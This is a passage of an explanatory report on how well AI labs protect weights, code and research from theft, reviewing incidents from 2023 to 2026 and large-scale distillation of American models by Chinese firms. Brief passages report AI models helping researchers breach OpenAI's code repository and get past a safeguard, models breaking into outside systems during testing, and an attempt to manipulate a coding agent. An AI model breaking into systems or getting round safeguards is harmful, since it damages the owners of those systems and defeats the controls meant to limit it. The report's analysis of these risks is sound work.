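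More companies also made voluntary promises like those of 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to invest in protecting their unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Like the companies at the White House in 2023, they didn't say how strong the protection would be.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The published ratings are few, and they rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

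| Date | Who gave the rating | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | A guess about most labs | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, about itself | Inside knowledge, measured against its own standard | Not able to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-day attacks |
| December 2026 | Reviews that the Financial Times reported | By Anthropic's account, RAND's work without access to internal systems | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |

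Taken at face value, the labs have moved up by about half a level in almost three years. That gain is so small that it might only reflect a difference in judgement between Ladish and the reviewers. But the other evidence makes some improvement likely. In 2022, Anthropic had a tiny security team and sensible but basic precautions. By 2026, it was a much harder target for a criminal gang, with limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights and a programme for monitoring its own staff.

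A state might find it harder too, and limits on outgoing data should cause some of the delay that Karnofsky had hoped for. But the effect may be small. A lab at SL3 is not expected to stop an SL4 operation, which has a budget of up to $10 million, and Wiblin thought China could easily afford a hundred times that.

The weights of frontier models have become more valuable to steal much faster than their defences have improved. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, and at $380 billion in February 2026, when the weights were still at ASL-3. These valuations are only a rough guide to what the weights are worth, because much of a company's value lies in its staff, customers and computers, which a thief can't copy. The models have also become more useful to intelligence services. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, released in 2026, to be so good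 at hacking that it offered the model by invitation only. A state that stole the weights would get that ability without the restrictions.

Labs also hold discoveries that they could not have made in 2023. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that recent undisclosed findings by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt sensitive data. A few pages of mathematics are much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights, and limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop such a theft.

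Attackers have better tools as well. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which reviewed how people had misused the company's models for hacking, concluded that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This affects the ratings because RAND's levels depend partly on how many people an attack takes. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work of an SL4 operation (an invented figure), ten people, the size of a criminal gang at SL3, could do what used to take 100. The gang would still lack a state's infrastructure, such as the means to tap telephone networks. But defences that used to stop criminals might no longer do so if a lab left them unchanged.

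Defenders can use AI too. Anthropic has had its models look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them. Limiting access to Mythos 5 was meant to give defenders a head start, but it is unclear how long such a head start lasts. According to ai.rud.is, equally capable models are already available without those limits. On the day of the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers with ties to China had apparently used AI tools to get into networks used by the CIA and the FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Most experts in the 2023 survey wanted labs to eventually match the security of intelligence agencies, but even that might not be enough now.

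Labs are probably closer to the security they need against criminals than they were in 2023. They are probably further from what they need against states, because their defences have improved by perhaps half a level while the reward for breaking them has multiplied. Anthropic explained its April 2026 security drive by saying that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". It has since improved its defences, but in August it still expected the problem to get harder.

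## What has been stolen or copied from AI labs since 2023

As of early December 2026, no lab had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Hackers and employees had gained access to other material, including staff discussions, chip designs and source code. According to the US government, Chinese companies had also copied abilities of the best American models by asking them millions of questions, which doesn't require breaking into a lab's systems.

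Ladish and Heim forecast in 2022 that states would increasingly target the labs. The table lists the main known incidents apart from the LLaMA leak. No court or investigator has publicly established that a state was behind any of them.

| Incident | Who did it | What they got | How it became public | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023 | A hacker, whom OpenAI took for a private individual | Staff discussions of the company's technology | A New York Times report in July 2024 | No |
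| Google, from 2022 | Linwei Ding, an engineer there | Thousands of pages on chips and data-centre software | An indictment in March 2024 | No |
| Mistral, January 2024 | An employee of a customer | A compressed copy of an older model | The copy appeared online | Yes, but not a frontier model's |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A small online group that included a contractor | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Members of the group showed journalists | No sign of it |
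| OpenAI, May 2026 | Attackers who tampered with outside software | Logins and certificates from two staff devices | OpenAI confirmed it | No, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, mid-2026 | Three professional bug hunters | Access to private source code | The bug hunters and the press, in September | None reported |

### Messages at OpenAI and files at Google

The New York Times reported that the 2023 hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public because, according to The Blaze's summary of the story, the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The Times also reported that the executives did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker had no ties to a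 foreign government.

Outsiders can't check that belief. The breach is an example of the risk to research ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later described. When OpenAI told the White House in July 2023 that it would protect its unreleased weights, the public judged that promise without knowing that someone had recently broken in.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and he then wrote *Lock Down the Labs*. The company said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

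Ding's case is better documented because it went to trial. He joined Google in May 2019 and began copying files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ladish and Heim published their essay around the same month. The files described the chips, hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train such models.

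Google did not uncover the full extent of this for about a year and a half. According to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*, Ding signed a statement in December 2023 assuring Google's investigators that he had kept no confidential information. Days later, the company learned that he had appeared in public in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his devices and reviewed its logs and surveillance footage. Google had more security staff than any other lab, but it discovered the full extent of the theft partly because Ding promoted his company in public.

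A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He wrote that nothing in the trial had linked Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme and to documents about building a version of Google's computing platform for China's needs. The judge did not think this proved what Ding intended during the period in question.

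On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The following month, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

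The Ding case strongly supports the early warnings about insiders, but it is weak evidence that states were stealing from labs. As the judge saw the facts, Ding wanted to build a business. China might still have benefited if the business had succeeded, so whether an employee is a spy or just ambitious matters less to a lab trying to keep its lead than it does to a court.

### The Mistral leak

In late January 2024, someone posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French company that sold access to its best models but didn't publish their weights. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

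Mistral had given the customer a copy to run, much as Meta had given LLaMA to researchers. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy's source but can't undo a leak. A watermark may deter a customer who could lose a contract, but a foreign intelligence service has little reason to care about one.

The Mistral leak is the clearest confirmed case since LLaMA of a model's weights getting out against its developer's wishes. But the leaked model was probably not Mistral's most valuable secret. Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, and had better models by then. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also responded mildly, suggesting that the person who posted the file might credit Mistral.

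### Unauthorised use of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it believed could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of outsiders had used the model on the day of the announcement. The Next Web reported that they belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where people collect information about unreleased AI models.

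One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices, some of which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The access therefore depended on weaknesses at two outside companies. Ladish and Heim warned in 2022 that attackers would go through suppliers, and this is the best example so far of such an attack on an AI lab.

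The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group's members had used Mythos regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, which suggests it may have learned of the problem from journalists. The company told reporters it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

These accounts contain no sign that the weights left Anthropic. In May, a trading bot on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, commented that the company had explicitly said the weights were not stolen. A bot's comment is a poor source, but it fits the rest of the evidence, because people who use a model through its normal interface receive its answers, not its weights.

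Anthropic could close the account, check whatever logs it had, and change how vendors reach the model, none of which would have recovered a stolen file. But the restricted release was meant to control who could use Mythos, and that control failed on the first day against a group of enthusiasts. A state that wanted to try the model could presumably have gained access too and, unlike the enthusiasts, would not have demonstrated it to the press.

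### Two break-ins at OpenAI in 2026

In May 2026 attackers got into two OpenAI employees' devices by tampering with software from outside the company. They took login credentials and certificates, which computers use to check that a program comes from OpenAI. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reported that OpenAI had found no sign of misuse when it cancelled the certificates, and that an outside firm found no effect on OpenAI's intellectual property. Ladish had named the makers of software libraries as a risk in his 2024 talk.

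A more serious break-in became public on 18 September. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small company that looks for security flaws in other companies' systems, had used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's private code repository. The repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI, which issued a fix within 14 hours.

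The date is uncertain. Deutscher writes that the files were open until 24 June, while Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron dating its attack to 25 July. Either way, the public learned of it weeks or months later.

The intruders didn't need a zero-day for every step, because one of the weaknesses was in outside software whose developers had fixed it about a year earlier. OpenAI's system had not received the fix. The 2022 essay predicted this problem for labs that rely on other people's code. Ladish and Heim could not have foreseen how much an AI model would help the intruders. According to Deutscher, an older version of Claude could not get past one of OpenAI's safeguards, but a newer version did so on the day it was released.

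Nobody has reported that Hacktron reached any weights. Ladish said in 2024 that source code was easier to steal than weights and plausibly more important, and the incident supports at least the first claim. A rival with enough chips might gain more from a year of OpenAI's research methods than from a model that would soon be out of date. Neither Hacktron nor OpenAI appears to have said whether anyone else got in the same way before Hacktron did.

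OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This danger was not the main focus of the early essays.

### How little silence proves

The absence of a known case in this record may be only weak evidence that states have not stolen a frontier model's weights. Its strength depends on how often such a theft would become public, as some simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows.

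Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has happened, and that one theft in five would have become public by now. Out of 100 possible cases, 50 include a theft, and the public has heard about it in 10 of those but not in the other 40. The remaining 50 cases include no theft, so there are 90 in which the public has heard of none. A theft happened in 40 of those 90, so hearing of no theft lowers the probability of one from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent.

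| Probability of a theft before considering the silence | Share of thefts that become public | Probability after hearing of none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 49% |
| 50% | 1 in 5 | 44% |
| 50% | 4 in 5 | 17% |
| 90% | 1 in 5 | 88% |

The lack of public reports that a state has stolen weights is somewhat better evidence against many thefts than against one. Suppose there have been either five thefts or none, and each theft independently has a one in five chance of becoming public. All five would stay secret only about 33 per cent of the time, so someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now give the five thefts a probability of about 25 per cent. The record is therefore very weak evidence about whether a state has ever stolen weights, but it does count against the idea that states do it routinely.

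The way the known incidents came to light suggests that the share could well be low. Miqu's leaker posted the file, the Mythos group gave a journalist a demonstration, and Hacktron reported itself. Ding promoted his company at a public event. People told the New York Times about the 2023 breach more than a year after OpenAI had decided to keep it private. A competent intelligence service would avoid nearly all of this behaviour, so the known incidents mostly involve people who did not try very hard to stay hidden, or who stopped trying.

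US securities rules require listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta to disclose break-ins that matter to investors, which would probably include the theft of a frontier model. But a company can disclose only what it has noticed, and officials can ask it to wait. A government that learned of a theft through its own spying might also prefer to keep it secret.

In May 2026, bettors on Manifold put a 41 per cent chance on Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta disclosing before 2027 that a proprietary model's weights had been stolen in a cyberattack. One of the bots in the market estimated about 25 per cent, because a theft would have to succeed, involve weights in particular, and be something the company chose to announce. Neither figure deserves much trust, because the market had only a few dozen traders, who were betting play money. Both figures also estimate the chance of a disclosure,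 and a theft could easily happen without one.

There is slightly better evidence that states are trying to steal from AI labs than that they have succeeded. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2026 that five hacking groups linked to China were targeting AI and technology companies, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). CrowdStrike sells protection from such groups, and many AI and technology companies don't train frontier models. Still, given China's long record of industrial espionage, it would be surprising if the frontier labs were not among the targets.

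### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights. The new model has different weights and may differ in size and design, but it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities.

Companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, according to Tom's Hardware. Stanford's Alpaca, trained on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, was a small case of distilling another organization's model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

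Anthropic has described far larger campaigns. Early in 2026 it accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated 10 June and seen by Reuters, it accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

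That is over 550 times as many exchanges as Alpaca had training examples. But over 45 days, it averages only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy ordinary customer could easily send. To detect this, Anthropic would have had to notice that the accounts were acting together.

The distillation also seems to have been cheap. Assuming each answer was 1,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, all 28.8 million answers would have cost about $720,000. RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a standard state hacking operation at SL4, and such an operation might fail. A company that can get much of what it wants through distillation for less than a tenth of that, with little risk of prison, has good reason to try it first.

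#### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. A White House memo in April had already made the general accusation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives the agencies' claims about each company.

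| Company | When | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | No date given | Extracted step-by-step reasoning and training data, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding agent |
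| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Copied reasoning and coding abilities |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. They also argued that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million, a figure critics of lab security had relied on, leaves out what the company spent on getting data through distillation. If they are right, people who took DeepSeek as proof that anyone can cheaply match a frontier lab were partly crediting it with work that frontier labs had paid for.

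The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on the development of AI in China. China's Ministry of Commerce had answered a similar accusation that summer, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

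The ministry was right that the technique is common. But Stanford's students paid OpenAI for their examples and published what they had done, while the agencies accused the six Chinese companies of using fake accounts and disguising where their requests came from. Fake accounts and disguised origins are hard to explain as normal research. The accusations are also hard for outsiders to verify, and much of the evidence presumably came from American companies that compete with the six. The Chinese companies did not reply, which leaves the agencies' version without a detailed rebuttal but is not an admission.

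The agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them. After years of warnings about state attackers, the most detailed official accusation was against commercial companies.

The agencies suggested that labs could quietly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objected that honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Labs have few options because they can't hide a model's answers from rivals, as they can its weights, while selling those answers to everyone else.

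### Whose prediction this supports

This gives some support to the LessWrong commenter who doubted in 2022 that espionage spreads much AI research. If the agencies are right about what is central to the six companies' strategy, stolen weights are probably not central to it. A lab could have met all of RAND's requirements for protecting weights and still lost these abilities to rivals who copied them by asking its models questions.

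But the commenter was thinking of ideas spreading openly, whereas this was a covert effort against the labs the early writers had named, by companies in the country those writers worried about most. The early writers were right that rivals would go to great lengths to get what the labs had. Muehlhauser's proposals have held up best, since they already included limits on distillation in April 2023, when most of the discussion was about hackers.

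Distillation also does less harm than weight theft to the careful lab Karnofsky imagined, because a rival can't distil a model until it has access to it. In the earlier example, a lab tested its model for four months before using it, and its rival was twelve months from having an equally good one. If the lab started selling access at month 4 and the rival needed three months to distil the model (another invented figure), the rival would have a rough equivalent at month 7. The lab would lose five of its eight months alone in the lead, as it would from a theft at month 6. But distillation could not put an untested copy of the lab's model into use while the lab was still testing, as a theft at month 0 could.

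That protection has limits. The rival's model would be new and have its own faults, which the lab's tests would not cover. Outsiders also sometimes reach a model before its general release, as in the Mythos incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in the April memo that distillation can remove a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), although he was referring to guardrails meant to keep answers ideologically neutral.

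The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) thinks the harm will grow. It argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is becoming able to speed up AI research. It notes that MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. AI's growing ability to speed up research is also why a stolen model might stop going out of date so quickly, and the same reasoning applies to distilled models to the extent that they are good enough to do research.

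Nobody outside these companies knows how good the distilled models are. Brundage thought people overstated what distillation could achieve, and Chinese developers publish plenty of research of their own. Cheap distillation could be part of the reason no weight theft has come to light, since a state has less reason to use its best hacking tools on something its companies can mostly get by querying American models. If American labs manage to block distillation and Chinese models then fall well behind, that would be good evidence that distillation had mattered a great deal. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, their developers may be good at research or may have found another way in, and it would be hard to tell which from the outside.
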